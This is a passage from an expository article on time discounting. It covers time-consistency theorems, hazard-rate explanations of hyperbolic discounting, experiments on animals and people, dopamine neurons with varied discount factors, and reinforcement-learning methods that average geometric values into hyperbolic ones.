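The sliding agent plans to wait for the 110, becomes indifferent six days before the first reward, and takes the 100 on day 30. The updating agent keeps to its plan. By day 30 its mean hazard rate has fallen to 0.25/8.5, or 0.029 a day, so waiting one more day reduces the reward's value by only about 3%. The third agent prefers the 100 throughout.

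On day 30, the sliding agent values the rewards exactly as the third agent does. On day 0, it reasoned as if one hazard rate would persist, so surviving to day 30 would be good evidence that day 31 would be safe. On day 30, it ignores that evidence and judges day 31 to be as dangerous as its first day, so no single prior over an outside hazard produces both judgements.

A trader could profit from this. If the sliding agent holds a claim to the 100, it will pay a small fee on day 0 to exchange it for a claim to the 110, and on day 30 it will pay up to 12 to change back. It then holds its original claim but has lost two fees. The updating agent would pay for the first exchange and refuse the second.

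### Which discount functions preserve plans

Lattimore and Hutter give an exact condition for keeping to a plan. Let d_a(t) be the weight that an agent of age a gives to a reward on date t. The weights may change with age in any way at all. The agent is time-consistent if, in every environment, the policy that looks best at one age still looks best at every later age. Their theorem is that this holds if and only if, for each age a, there is a positive number α_a such that

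d_a(t) = α_a d_0(t) for every date t from a onwards.

In other words, ageing may multiply all the remaining weights by a common factor, but it may not change their ratios.

One direction is easy to prove. Multiplying every weight by α_a multiplies every policy's value by α_a, so the best policy does not change.

For the other direction, consider an environment with a single decision, between a reward r₁ on date t₁ and a reward r₂ on a later date t₂. Choose the rewards so that the agent is indifferent at the start, which means r₁/r₂ = d_0(t₂)/d_0(t₁). If the ratio of the two weights is different at age a, the agent is no longer indifferent then, and a slight change in one reward would make it strictly prefer one option at the start and the other at age a. It would not be time-consistent, so the ratio for each pair of dates must stay the same as the agent ages. Applying this to consecutive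 dates shows that the weights on all dates are multiplied by the same factor α_a.

The sliding agent in the table fails this test. On day 0, the weight of day 31 is 8.5/8.75, or 0.97, times the weight of day 30, but on day 30 the ratio is 0.8. The agent will therefore change its mind whenever the later reward is between about 103 and 125.

An agent that updates its discount function as it survives is time-consistent for any survival function. At age a its weight for date t is S(t)/S(a), and S(a) is the same for every future date, so the rescaling factor α_a is 1/S(a). The agent doesn't need to recalculate its weights as it ages, because the original S(t), fixed to calendar dates, ranks its remaining options the same way. This holds even for an agent that knows something will stop it right after step 50. Lattimore and Hutter note that every time-consistent discount comes from one list of weights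 fixed to dates, up to rescaling.

In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz proved the best-known special case, that if the weights slide, so that d_a(t) depends only on the delay t − a, then only geometric discounting is time-consistent. Moving from age 0 to age 1 shifts the whole curve by one step. Time consistency requires the shifted curve to be a multiple of the old one, so every step of delay must multiply the weight by the same number.

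Callender argues in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* that non-exponential discounting is often rational. Economists and philosophers often take Strotz's theorem to show that a rational person must discount exponentially, and Callender traces this reading to the worry that others can exploit someone whose preferences reverse. The updating agent supports Callender's conclusion. It discounts non-exponentially, but its preferences never reverse because it updates its discount function as it survives instead of restarting the same function at each new date.

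### The agent that always looks two steps ahead

A sliding discount can leave an agent with no reward. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that counts the present reward and the next one in full and ignores everything after that. At each step it can move right, for no reward, or move up and collect a single reward. The reward for moving up is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. At the first step the agent compares 1/2 now with 2/3 next and moves right, intending to move up at the second step. At the second step it compares 2/3 now with 3/4 next and moves right again. Because the next reward is always larger, it never moves up.

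At every step, an agent with these weights reasons as if it were certain to stop after one more reward, and it never corrects this assumption even though it is wrong every time. A geometric agent with γ = 0.9 does well in the same environment. It values moving up at the first four steps at 0.50, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.58, so it moves up at the third step and collects 3/4. An updating hyperbolic agent with k = 0.25 per step collects 2/3 at the second step, as it planned to.

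So does a sliding hyperbolic agent with the same k, since it values 2/3 immediately more than 3/4 a step later. Inconsistency leads to disaster only in some environments. Lattimore and Hutter point out that game-playing programs commonly search to a fixed depth and that this seldom hurts their play much, presumably because few games reward endless delay. They also prove that the loss, measured by the agent's original weights, is small if the weights change little from one age to the next, so rounding errors in a geometric discount are harmless.

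An agent that knows its preferences will change can plan around them by treating each of its later decisions as a different player's move. The two-step example has two stable arrangements, one in which the agent moves up at every odd step, which yields 1/2, and one in which it moves up at every even step, which yields 2/3. The agent should wait if it expects to move up next time, and otherwise take the reward now. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a stable arrangement always exists under mild conditions, but they regard the lack of a unique one as a reason to choose a time-consistent discount from the start.

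Such an arrangement can also be very hard to compute. In *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023) study an agent whose discount factor changes from step to step. They show that deciding whether some stable arrangement begins with a particular action is EXPTIME-hard, so the time needed grows exponentially in the worst case. With a constant discount factor, finding the best policy takes only polynomial time.

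### Becoming far-sighted with age

If each reward's weight is fixed to its date, an agent can look further ahead as it gets older without ever changing its mind. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, gives the example of a weight of 1/(n(n+1)) for the nth reward. At step n, the next n rewards carry half the remaining weight, so the agent looks about as far ahead as it is old. Hutter finds this appealing because nobody has to choose a time scale in advance, and remarks that people seldom seem to plan more years ahead than they have lived.

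Hutter's weights also follow, up to a constant factor, from a prior with density 2p over the stopping chance p, which gives S(t) = 2/((t+1)(t+2)). An agent with this prior initially considers a high stopping chance more likely than a low one. At step n, it expects n + 1 more rewards, including the current one.

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) compared the two kinds of discount in a simulation. At every step, an agent could take a reward of 4 or follow a six-step route to a reward of 1,000. An agent that weighted a reward at date t by t^(−1.01) took the small reward for about the first 100 of its 200 steps, then mixed the two options, and finally followed the route every time. The researchers checked each action against the plan from the step before and found that they always matched.

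At one setting, an agent with a sliding hyperbola planned at every step to take the 4 now and start along the route at the next step, so it never started. Its total was 792, against 33,000 for always following the route. The paper gives this agent's k as 1.8, which is hard to reconcile with its own formula. At k = 1.8, starting at once is worth about 100, while taking the 4 and starting one step later is worth about 89, so the agent should start immediately. By the formula, endless delay in this environment requires a k above about 8, so the reported setting probably did not produce this behaviour.

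### Dasgupta and Maskin's objection

Dasgupta and Maskin argue that Sozou's model cannot explain the reversals that made hyperbolic discounting interesting to economists. They borrow an example from Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. In February, most people would rather spend seven hours on a tax return on April 1 than eight hours on April 15. As April 1 approaches, many of them want to put it off until April 15.

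In this example, the hazard is an event that makes the chore unnecessary, such as Congress repealing the tax laws. If no such event has happened by late March, the person should conclude that these events are rarer than they seemed. Dasgupta and Maskin infer that the person should then discount the future less than before, and so be more determined to do the work on April 1. Sozou's model would then predict the opposite of what people do.

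Dasgupta and Maskin are right that the model gives no reversal, but it does not make the person more determined over time either. The choice of date matters only if the chore still exists on April 1, so the February plan already uses the hazard rate the person will believe in by then. The updating agent in the table values the later reward at 1.07 times the earlier one on every date. Dasgupta and Maskin also consider a known hazard rate that falls with time, and correctly say that preferences between the two dates would then stay the same. But a known rate of k/(1+kt) gives exactly the same survival function as Sozou's prior, so preferences must stay the same in both cases.

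The updating agent becomes more patient about a fixed delay from the present as it survives. On day 0, it would want 125 tomorrow in exchange for 100 today, but on day 30 it would accept 103.

Dasgupta and Maskin themselves attribute reversals to uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. In their example, a blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a more distant blackberry bush, whose fruit is worth more but will probably ripen later. Either crop might ripen early. As time passes and neither does, the bird loses some of the chance of an early meal. This loss is larger for the blackberries because they are worth more, so the bird may start by waiting for them and later switch to the raspberries.

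Suppose crows arrive at a known rate of 0.1 a day. The raspberries are worth 100 and should ripen on day 10, and the blackberries are worth 130 and should ripen on day 15. Judged from day 0, each crop has a 5% chance of ripening on any given day before its expected date. On day 0 the blackberries are worth 58 to the bird and the raspberries 50. On day 5 the blackberries are worth 71 and the raspberries 67. The two values are equal soon after day 7, and just before day 10 the blackberries are worth 91 and the raspberries 100.

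This bird discounts exponentially, at 0.1 a day, and is time-consistent. Its best plan on day 0 is to watch the blackberries for a week and then move if they are still unripe, so it has no reason to prevent itself from moving. Animals and people do sometimes restrict their own later choices, and Dasgupta and Maskin explain this by adding that evolution has fitted their urges to typical uncertainty. In an unusual situation where the dates are certain, the same urges cause a switch that the animal would do better to avoid.

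The result depends on how likely each reward is to arrive early relative to the other. If only the nearer reward might come early, it becomes less attractive as the agent waits without receiving it, and the predicted reversal need not occur. Dasgupta and Maskin also prove a version for unpleasant tasks, but it requires a chance that the task will fall due early, which is harder to imagine for a tax return than early arrival is for a berry.

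### Halevy's theorem

The updating agent has no pure time preference, but *Diminishing Impatience* (Halevy, 2005) covers people who may have one. A consumer has a fixed stock to use up over a life of unknown length. At age a, the weight on consumption at date t is the survival probability S(t)/S(a) multiplied by a pure discount that depends only on the delay t − a. Halevy proves that, whatever the survival curve, a consumer who updates by Bayes' rule keeps to the original plan if and only if the pure discount is exponential.

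This follows from Lattimore and Hutter's condition. The survival part of the weight depends on the calendar date, so as the agent ages, it is only multiplied by a constant across all remaining dates. The pure discount depends on the delay from the present, and by Strotz's theorem it must be exponential for the agent to stay time-consistent. Halevy notes that Stuart Burness had already extended Strotz's result in 1976 to discounts that depend on both the planning date and the consumption date.

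Halevy's second theorem is about diminishing impatience, which means that a given wait matters less to someone the further off it is. The overall discount rate at date t is the constant pure rate plus the hazard rate at t. A time-consistent person therefore shows diminishing impatience if and only if the hazard rate falls with time.

Omar Azfar's *Rationalizing Hyperbolic Discounting* (1999) had reached a similar conclusion for a special case. By Halevy's account, Azfar added exponential time preference to an unknown constant hazard and found that the apparent discount rate declines while choices remain consistent. Azfar also noted that Weitzman's averaging over an unknown discount rate does lead to inconsistent choices. A person learns something about the hazard of dying by surviving, but nothing about the right rate for weighing future generations, so in Weitzman's case no update offsets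 the passing of time.

Halevy intends an uncertain lifetime to represent any reason a reward might not arrive, and gives the example of promises. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the person making a promise keeps all their promises and a 20% chance that they keep none, and that the person choosing has no pure time preference. The chooser prefers 100 now to a promise of 110 next week, which is worth 88. But they prefer a promise of 110 in 53 weeks, also worth 88, to a promise of 100 in 52 weeks, which is worth 80. If the 100 does arrive after 52 weeks, it shows that the promises are reliable, so the 110 is effectively certain and the chooser still prefers to wait.

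The theorem explains diminishing impatience much better when the risk is a broken promise than when it is death, because human mortality rises with age. Halevy shows that learning can still outweigh ageing if people begin unsure of how frail they are. If everyone's hazard rate grows in proportion to e^(bt), and its starting level has a gamma prior with shape c and mean k, the averaged hazard rate falls with time when b is less than k/c. For a machine with k = 0.01 and an exponential prior, this means wear must raise the hazard by less than 1% a step. Adult death rates, however, double roughly every eight years, so b is about 0.09 a year. With an exponential prior, a young adult would have to start out expecting a 9% risk of death in the first year, which is far above the real risk.

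### Two meanings of "hyperbolic discounting"

Dasgupta and Maskin trace the dispute to two uses of the term "hyperbolic discounting". Sozou uses it to compare different choices made on the same day, as when someone takes 100 today over 110 tomorrow but would choose 110 in 31 days over 100 in 30. The other use describes one choice at different times, as when the person who preferred the 110 a month ahead changes to the 100 when the day comes. The updating agent discounts hyperbolically only in the first sense. The blackbird may do so in the second, although its discount rate is constant.

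Getting from the first to the second requires assuming that the discount function slides. Many authors assume this without comment. *It will be worth it, in the end*, for example, draws a hyperbola, shows that a distant pair of rewards has the opposite ranking from a near pair, and predicts that preferences will reverse when the distant pair becomes near. Some deep-learning agents also use a sliding hyperbola. Feigenbaum (2015), in *Equivalent Representations of Non-Exponential Discounting Models*, distinguishes two ways a household can apply a discount function to saving. It can follow the function as a fixed plan or start it afresh at every moment, and the two give the same model only if the function is exponential.

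Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, distinguishes three properties of preferences. Preferences are stationary if, on a given day, adding the same delay to both rewards never changes the choice. They are time-invariant if the person makes the same choice whenever the delays from the present are the same. They are time-consistent if the ranking of two dated rewards stays the same as the dates approach. Any two of these properties imply the third. An exponential discounter with a fixed rate has all three. The sliding hyperbolic agent has only time invariance, and the updating agent has only time consistency.

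An experiment that asks people about near and distant rewards in a single session tests only whether their preferences are stationary. In 2005, every experiment Halevy knew of was of this kind. The later paper also examined choices over time, and at least half of the subjects were time-consistent.

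## Comparing the hazard explanation with the choices of people and animals

If people and animals discount because a delayed reward might be lost, those who think loss is more likely should discount more steeply, and evidence that the payer is reliable should make them more patient. Someone who correctly updates their estimate of the risk should also keep to their plan as the reward dates approach. Researchers can test these predictions by asking people how likely rewards are to still arrive after a delay, letting them see the payer deliver rewards, and offering them the same choice again weeks later. A hyperbolic curve is not enough to confirm the hazard explanation, because other processes produce the same shape.

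### The evidence for hyperbolic curves

In 1987 the psychologist James Mazur published a method for finding the delays at which a pigeon is indifferent between two rewards. The bird pecks one key for a small amount of grain after a fixed delay, or another key for a larger amount after an adjustable delay. The apparatus lengthens the adjustable delay when the bird keeps choosing the larger amount and shortens it when the bird keeps choosing the smaller one. The delay eventually settles around the point of indifference. Mazur repeated the procedure with other fixed delays.

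Suppose the larger reward is three times the smaller one. A bird that discounts geometrically at rate λ is indifferent when the longer delay exceeds the shorter one by ln 3/λ, whatever the shorter delay is. A hyperbolic bird is indifferent when

longer delay = 3 × shorter delay + 2/k.

If a bird that discounts geometrically will wait up to 2 seconds for the larger reward when the smaller one is immediate, it will wait up to 12 seconds when the smaller one takes 10. A bird that discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per second, which is about typical for pigeons, would also wait up to 2 seconds in the first case, but up to 32 in the second. Mazur's pigeons behaved like the hyperbolic bird, in that each extra second of delay to the smaller reward added more than a second to the delay they would accept for the larger one.

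The psychologists Leonard Green and Joel Myerson found similar curves in people, mostly using hypothetical sums of money. They fitted the function 1/(1+kt)^s and usually found an exponent s below 1. An agent with a gamma prior over the hazard rate has the same discount function, with s equal to the prior's shape parameter c. When c is below 1, the agent's expected lifetime is infinite, so these people discount as if theirs were too. In a 1994 experiment, Green, Fristoe and Myerson added the same delay to a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one, and people tended to switch from the smaller to the larger.

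The pigeons' k is hard to interpret as a belief about risk. With k = 1 per second, a bird acts as if it had an even chance of getting food that is one second away, although the food in the apparatus reliably arrives. If the bird had Sozou's prior and treated every trial as evidence about one hazard rate, 1,000 seconds of waiting without a loss would reduce k to about 0.001. Evolution may have given pigeons a fixed rule suited to riskier conditions, but then their discounting would not track the risk they actually face, and measuring that risk could not test the explanation.

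### Asking people about the risk

The first prediction is easier to test in people because they can report their beliefs. The economists Uri Benzion, Amnon Rapoport and Joseph Yagil gave the name "implicit risk" hypothesis to the idea that people see delayed rewards as risky even when nobody mentions a risk.

*Subjective Hazard Rates Rationalize "Irrational" Temporal Preferences* (Luhmann and Bixter, 2014) reviews two early tests. In 2007, Patak and Reynolds asked people how certain they felt of receiving various delayed rewards. Certainty fell with delay, and people's answers predicted how steeply they discounted. Takahashi and colleagues, also in 2007, found that the judged probability of receiving a reward falls hyperbolically with delay. However, their participants always made the money choices first, and the instructions told them to consider those choices when judging the probabilities.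 This procedure alone could have made the probability judgments match the choices.

Luhmann and Bixter tried to avoid this problem by asking about hazard rates, whose connection with discounting is less obvious. They gave 43 students six everyday scenarios, such as an open seat on a college course, a coupon that might expire and an item on sale at Macy's. The students judged how likely each thing was to stay available for a further period, given that it had already lasted for a short, medium or long time. Their average answers were 0.48, 0.50 and 0.53 respectively, and 0.44 when they weren't told how long it had lasted. So the students thought that things that had already lasted longer were more likely to remain available, as they should if they believed the hazard rate was constant but were unsure of its value, or if they believed it falls with time.

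The students also stated what sooner sum would be worth as much to them as a later one. Those whose risk judgements implied a more hyperbolic survival curve also tended to have more hyperbolic discount curves, with a rank correlation of 0.37. But the overall level of risk they saw did not correlate significantly with how steeply they discounted. This is a problem for the hazard explanation, since more risk should mean more discounting. One possible reason is that the scenarios had nothing to do with the payments. Someone may expect seats on a course to disappear quickly and still trust a payer, and the students' risk estimates varied a lot between scenarios.

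Luhmann and Bixter summarise another experiment, in which people chose between $16 now and an 85% chance of $44 in 12 days. Some had first considered the $44 with only the delay, and others with only the risk. Those who had seen the delay first were more likely to accept the gamble. Luhmann and Bixter interpret this to mean that thinking about a delay already brings risk to mind, so stating the risk afterwards adds little. The result suggests that people associate delay with risk, but it doesn't measure how much of their discounting the association explains.

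### Asking the same people again

Halevy's 2015 experiment tested the other two predictions with first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. Because the students attended weekly tutorials anyway, collecting a later payment took little extra effort. Each student stated the smallest payment in one week that they would accept instead of $100 today, and the smallest payment in five weeks that they would accept instead of $100 in four weeks. Four weeks later, when that $100 was available immediately, Halevy's assistants asked the second question again. A coin toss decided which of a student's two answers to this question counted. The students also answered the same questions about $10.

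Comparing the first two answers shows whether a student treats near and distant weeks differently, and comparing the last two shows whether the student keeps to a plan. The table gives the counts for $100, including those from a second version in which the gap was five weeks and the students did not know they would face the same question again.

| Pattern of answers | Main experiment | Second version | Who would answer this way |
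|---|---|---|---|
| All three the same | 41 | 22 | An agent with a known, constant hazard rate |
| Near and distant weeks differ, plan kept | 15 | 3 | An agent that updates an uncertain hazard rate, if more patient about the distant week |
| Near and distant weeks differ, plan changed, same answer whenever the $100 is immediate | 12 | 6 | An agent with a sliding hyperbola, if more patient about the distant week |
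| Near and distant weeks the same, plan changed | 25 | 12 | Neither hyperbolic agent |
| All three different | 24 | 16 | Neither hyperbolic agent |
| Total | 117 | 59 | |

About 48% of students in the main experiment kept exactly to their plan, or 60% if we ignore differences of one dollar. Only 3 of the 117 showed the full pattern of a sliding hyperbola, becoming more patient about the distant week and then reversing. Only 8 showed the full pattern of an updating agent. Another seven also treated the two weeks differently and kept to their plan, but they were less patient about the distant week. Halevy suggests that they may have expected to miss more tutorials near the end of term.

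The answers came in steps of one dollar, which is too coarse to detect the mildest hyperbolic discounting. Students wanted an average of $103.68 in a week instead of $100 today. An agent with Sozou's prior who wanted the same amount would want about $103.20 in the distant comparison. The difference is less than a dollar, so the agent would often give the same answer to both questions, and some of the 41 students in the first row may have been hyperbolic. The experiment is better at detecting strong distrust of the payer, as in Halevy's example of a promise.

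Halevy found little sign that distrust of the payer caused much of the discounting. He divided each tutorial group in the main experiment into two waves a week apart, so that before choosing, students in the second wave saw some of the first wave collect their money. If distrust had caused much of the discounting, the second wave should have been more patient, but none of the six measures differed significantly between the waves. However, the students may already have trusted the experimenters, in which case seeing others get paid would have removed little doubt.

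The average student also became less patient over the month, wanting $104.92 to wait a week instead of taking $100 immediately, up from $103.68 at the start. An agent that learns from experience that a payer is reliable should become more patient. Halevy points to a need for cash as an explanation. In the main experiment, 25 students always chose the immediate payment on at least one of the two $100 lists that offered one, and only 4 of those students answered both lists the same way. Someone who has run out of money can become impatient without thinking that the payer is any less reliable.

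Money may also be a poor test of reversals. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger found that people were inconsistent about when to do unpleasant tasks but consistent about when to receive money. Halevy objects that the participants made their first decisions about the tasks in a laboratory and their later ones online, so the change of setting could have caused the inconsistency.

### Reversals without a mistake about the hazard

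A person can update the hazard rate correctly and still reverse their preference. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that most people prefer a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair of chances is the first pair divided by four, so nobody who maximises expected utility can have both preferences. Economists call this the common ratio effect.

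Suppose that a reward of 3,000 has a 25% chance of surviving until its due date, and a reward of 4,000 has a 20% chance of surviving until its later due date. A person with these preferences plans to wait for the 4,000. If both rewards survive until the first date, the chances become 100% and 80%, and the person takes the 3,000.

Saito (2015), in *A Relationship between Risk and Time Preferences*, proves that this connection is general. The proof assumes that a reward available today is certain and that the chance of a reward surviving falls continuously to zero as the delay grows. A person who discounts only because of this risk then shows hyperbolic preference reversals over time if and only if they show the common ratio effect. A person who maximises expected utility never reverses, like the updating agent. Saito points out that the falling hazard rate Green and Myerson (1996) used to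 explain hyperbolic discounting therefore cannot produce reversals over time.

The reversals that Halevy observed are therefore evidence against the combination of a hazard, correct updating and expected utility, but they don't rule out a hazard. If Saito's mechanism explains them, the people who reverse their choices should also be the ones who treat small probabilities inconsistently. The evidence on similar links is mixed. Saito reports that Epper, Fehr-Duda and Bruhin found a strong correlation between how unevenly people weigh probabilities and how fast their discount rates decline, while Dean and Ortoleva did not find this kind of connection between risk and time preferences.

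### Larger rewards and smaller discounts

People discount large sums less steeply than small ones, but the chance that a payer disappears, or that the recipient dies, does not depend on the sum. In Halevy's main experiment, the students wanted on average $103.68 in a week instead of $100 today, and $10.59 instead of $10. If risk were their only reason for discounting, they would have to believe the same payer had a 3.6% chance of failing to pay the larger sum and a 5.6% chance of failing to pay the smaller one.

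The effort of collecting a later payment does not fully reconcile the hazard explanation with the students' answers. This effort matters more when the sum is small, and a 3.3% risk with a collection cost of about 24 cents would fit both answers. But when both payments are in the future, the cost applies to both, and the students still discounted the smaller sum more, with average answers of $104.21 and $10.59. People may also be more likely to forget a small payment, or expect a payer to take more care over a large one. These are real size-dependent risks, but anyone who uses them to defend the hazard explanation should measure them separately. In the wild, a large meal may attract more thieves than a small one, which would make animals discount it more.

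Green and Myerson found that people discount larger rewards less steeply when the rewards are delayed, but more steeply when they are uncertain. If people simply converted a delay into a probability and treated it like a stated one, the size of the reward should affect both kinds of discounting in the same direction. Delay must therefore also affect their choices in some other way, even if risk is part of the reason they discount.

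### Other explanations for the same curve

When experiments compare a reward today with a later one, a more distant date also means a longer interval between the two rewards. Daniel Read argues that the length of the interval is what matters. In his account, which he calls subadditive discounting, people discount more in total when an interval is split into parts. Suppose someone is indifferent between 100 today and 120 in six months, and between 120 in six months and 144 in a year. If a survival curve explained these choices, the person would also be indifferent between 100 today and 144 in a year, because the chance of lasting the year is the product of the chances for its two halves. A subadditive discounter might accept 130 in a year instead of 100 today. Halevy reports that Read's experiments supported subadditive discounting and contradicted the hyperbolic predictions.

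Animals may instead maximise their reward per unit of time. If a reward of size A takes D seconds to arrive and I seconds then pass before the next choice, the reward rate is A/(I+D). This is proportional to 1/(1+D/I), a hyperbola with k = 1/I, even though the reward is not at risk. Lengthening the gap between choices should make an animal that maximises its reward rate more patient, but should have no effect on one that discounts only because it might lose the reward.

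McGuire and Kable (2011), in *Time-interval statistics adaptively modulate decision makers' willingness to wait for delayed outcomes*, studied this kind of choice with 40 people in a New Jersey shopping mall. Each had ten minutes to earn money by waiting for 15-cent rewards, and could give up at any moment to collect one cent and start again, with two seconds between attempts. For half of the participants, the delays were spread evenly between 0 and 12 seconds. The other half faced mostly short delays and a few very long ones. For this group, a quarter of the delays were under 0.8 seconds, half were under 3.6 and a quarter were over 15.9, with a maximum of 90.

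With evenly spread delays, the best policy is never to give up. After eight seconds, for example, the reward is at most four seconds away. With the other distribution, a long wait suggests that the delay is one of the very long ones. Someone who has already waited 3.6 seconds has an even chance of waiting at least 12 more seconds, so the best policy is to give up after a few seconds. Someone who perfectly followed the best policy for either distribution would earn about $11.25.

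McGuire and Kable measured how much of the first 11 seconds people were willing to wait. The median was 9.73 seconds in the first group and 3.34 in the second, and the groups began to diverge within about a minute. Median earnings were $10.69 and $7.29, respectively. The second group learned to give up sooner but still earned much less than it could have.

McGuire and Kable note that uncertainty about a constant arrival rate produces the same sort of long-tailed distribution. The mathematics is Sozou's, but the uncertain rate applies to the reward's arrival instead of its loss. A long wait therefore suggests that the arrival rate is low, so a person may reasonably start to wait and then stop. An observer who didn't know what delays the person expected could mistake this for a failure of self-control.

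The average reward rate also matters. *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence* found that people gave up sooner when they were earning money faster, presumably because waiting then meant forgoing more money. But reward rate cannot be the whole explanation, because *Decision Makers Calibrate Behavioral Persistence on the Basis of Time-Interval Experience* reports that people also adjusted how long they waited when the conditions had matching reward rates and differed in whether waiting was worthwhile.

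### Dopamine neurons with different discount factors

A brain could produce a hyperbolic curve by storing values at several discount factors and averaging them. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, showed that a computer model built this way discounts hyperbolically. In 2025 two papers in *Nature* reported that individual dopamine neurons in mice have different discount factors. These neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it gets or now expects. They fire in a burst when a cue predicts a reward, and the burst is usually weaker when the reward will come later.

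In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) trained eight mice to associate four odours with water that arrived after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. They recorded from 78 confirmed dopamine neurons and analysed the 50 with clear enough responses. Some neurons responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay, while the responses of others declined gradually as the delay grew. A geometric curve fitted the responses of single neurons better than a hyperbolic one did.

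The neurons' discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. At a factor of 0.56, a reward's weight falls to 37% after 1.7 seconds, the time constant. Factors one standard deviation below and above the mean give time constants of about 1 and 4 seconds. An equal average of three neurons, one at the mean and one at each of these two factors, gives a reward ten seconds away a weight of 2.5%, compared with 0.3% for the neuron at the mean alone.

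In a second task, mice watched a virtual corridor move past and received water at the end. Some of the 90 neurons fired more and more as the reward approached, and others less and less. Differences in discount factors can explain this. The reward's value rises as it gets closer, and a neuron's activity depends on whether that value rises faster than the neuron's discount factor implies. Masset and colleagues recorded 43 neurons in both tasks and estimated each neuron's discount factor separately in each task. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.45, which suggests that the discount factor is partly a stable property of the cell.

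The other *Nature* paper, *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (2025), analyses 43 neurons from six mice, although two of the mice supplied 29 of them. Sousa (2024) describes the experiment in a doctoral thesis. Odours predicted water after 0, 1.5, 3 or 6 seconds, and the neurons again had a wide range of discount factors. Five appeared to have factors above 1, which would give later rewards more weight, but this may be an artefact because three of the five recordings did not include the zero delay.

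A small reward soon and a large reward later can have the same value under one discount factor, but their values differ under others, so the pattern across neurons with different discount factors shows when the reward will come. Both groups could estimate the delay from the neurons' responses to the odour. In Sousa's data, the estimated delay was shorter on trials where the mice began licking earlier, which suggests that the estimate reflects what the animals expected.

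Masset and colleagues propose that the brain should weight its horizons according to its uncertainty about the hazard rate, as in Sozou's model. Neither experiment tested this, because neither varied the risk of losing a reward after the cue. In Masset and colleagues' data, the neurons' discount factors did not correlate with a measure of discounting based on the mice's licking. Having many discount factors helps an animal learn when rewards arrive, so this would be useful even if rewards were never lost.

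Some evidence suggests that the discount factors adapt to the timing of rewards. When the researchers removed the longest delay, the neurons' discount factors fell, but the change was barely significant (p = 0.04, one-sided). Removing the shortest delay did not reliably raise them. Sousa's explanation is that a limited number of neurons should concentrate on the delays that actually occur. A test of hazard beliefs would keep the delays fixed and sometimes cancel the reward after the cue. If cancellations occurred at a constant rate, mice that learned this rate should begin to discount more geometrically. If the rate varied between sessions and the mice could not tell which rate applied, their choices at the start of a session should stay closer to hyperbolic.

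## Training one agent on many discount factors

A learning program can also store values at many discount factors. This is useful in practice because the usual methods for learning values from experience assume a geometric discount.

### Why learning step by step needs a geometric discount

Most reinforcement learning programs use the Bellman equation to learn from each step as it happens. Suppose a program takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′, where its next action is a′. It then moves its estimate of Q(s, a) a little way towards

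r + γ Q(s′, a′).

The program doesn't have to wait for the later rewards, because Q(s′, a′) already estimates their total. This works because a geometric discount gives every later reward exactly γ times as much weight at s as at s′.

Under a hyperbolic discount with k = 1, the next three rewards have weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 at s, but 1, 1/2 and 1/3 at the next state, s′. The ratios of the weights at s to those at s′ are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, so no single number converts the value at s′ into the value at s.

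A programmer could ignore this and multiply by 1/(1+k) at every step. Kurth-Nelson and Redish simulated a program that did so during a wait of ten time steps, represented either as one long state or as a chain of ten short ones. It discounted hyperbolically across the long state but geometrically across the chain. With k = 1, a reward at the end of the wait would keep 1/11 of its value with the long state and (1/2)^10, or about 0.001, with the chain. An agent that expects the environment to draw a new hazard rate at every step would discount as the program did across the chain.

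Their own model avoids the problem by dividing the agent into many micro-agents, each with its own table of values and its own discount factor, drawn at random between 0 and 1. Each micro-agent learns with ordinary geometric discounting, and the whole agent chooses actions by combining their votes. With 200 micro-agents, the average discount was almost exactly hyperbolic, and it stayed hyperbolic across the chain of short states. The model also matched Mazur's pigeons in how much longer it would wait for a larger reward as the delay to the smaller one grew.

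The separate tables were essential. When Kurth-Nelson and Redish made all the micro-agents share one table, discounting across the chain became geometric again. With a shared table, each step applies an average discount to a value that is already an average, so the table doesn't record which part of the value belongs to which discount factor.

### Combining geometric values into a hyperbolic one

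Fedus and colleagues extended this idea to deep neural networks and to other discount functions. Their derivation for the hyperbolic case has three steps:

1. For any delay t, the integral of γ^(kt) over γ from 0 to 1 is γ^(kt+1)/(kt+1) evaluated between those limits, which is 1/(1+kt).
2. The hyperbolic value of a policy is Σ E[r_t]/(1+kt). By step 1, this equals Σ E[r_t] ∫ (γ^k)^t dγ.
3. If the totals are finite, the sum and the integral can change places. The result is ∫ Q^(γ^k) dγ, where Q^(γ^k) is the policy's ordinary Q-value with discount factor γ^k.

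The hyperbolic value is therefore a plain average of exponentially discounted values. With k = 0.05, half of the weight in this average is on discount factors above 0.5^0.05, or about 0.966.

This integral is the same average over possible hazard rates as before, under Sozou's prior. If u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, then −k ln u has an exponential distribution with mean k, just as the hazard rate does under that prior, and u^k is the chance of surviving one step at that hazard rate.

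The general rule uses a weight w(γ) for each discount factor. If a discount function d(t) equals ∫ w(γ) γ^t dγ, then the policy's value under d is ∫ w(γ) Q^γ dγ. For an agent whose prior over the hazard rate has density f, the weight is

w(γ) = f(−ln γ)/γ.

Sozou's prior gives the weight w(γ) = (1/k) γ^(1/k−1). The average is the same as before, but taken over discount factors instead of hazard rates. When k = 0.05, the weight is 20γ^19, which is tiny except near γ = 1. Fedus and colleagues found that this sharp peak led to larger errors when they replaced the integral with a finite sum. A uniform prior on the hazard rate from 0 to 2k gives a weight of 1/(2kγ) for discount factors between e^(−2k) and 1, and zero below that.

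The rule holds when all the Q-values describe the same policy. Standard Q-learning, which Fedus and colleagues build on, instead estimates the value of acting optimally under each discount factor, and the best later actions may differ between factors. Adding up those values can therefore give a total higher than any single policy achieves.

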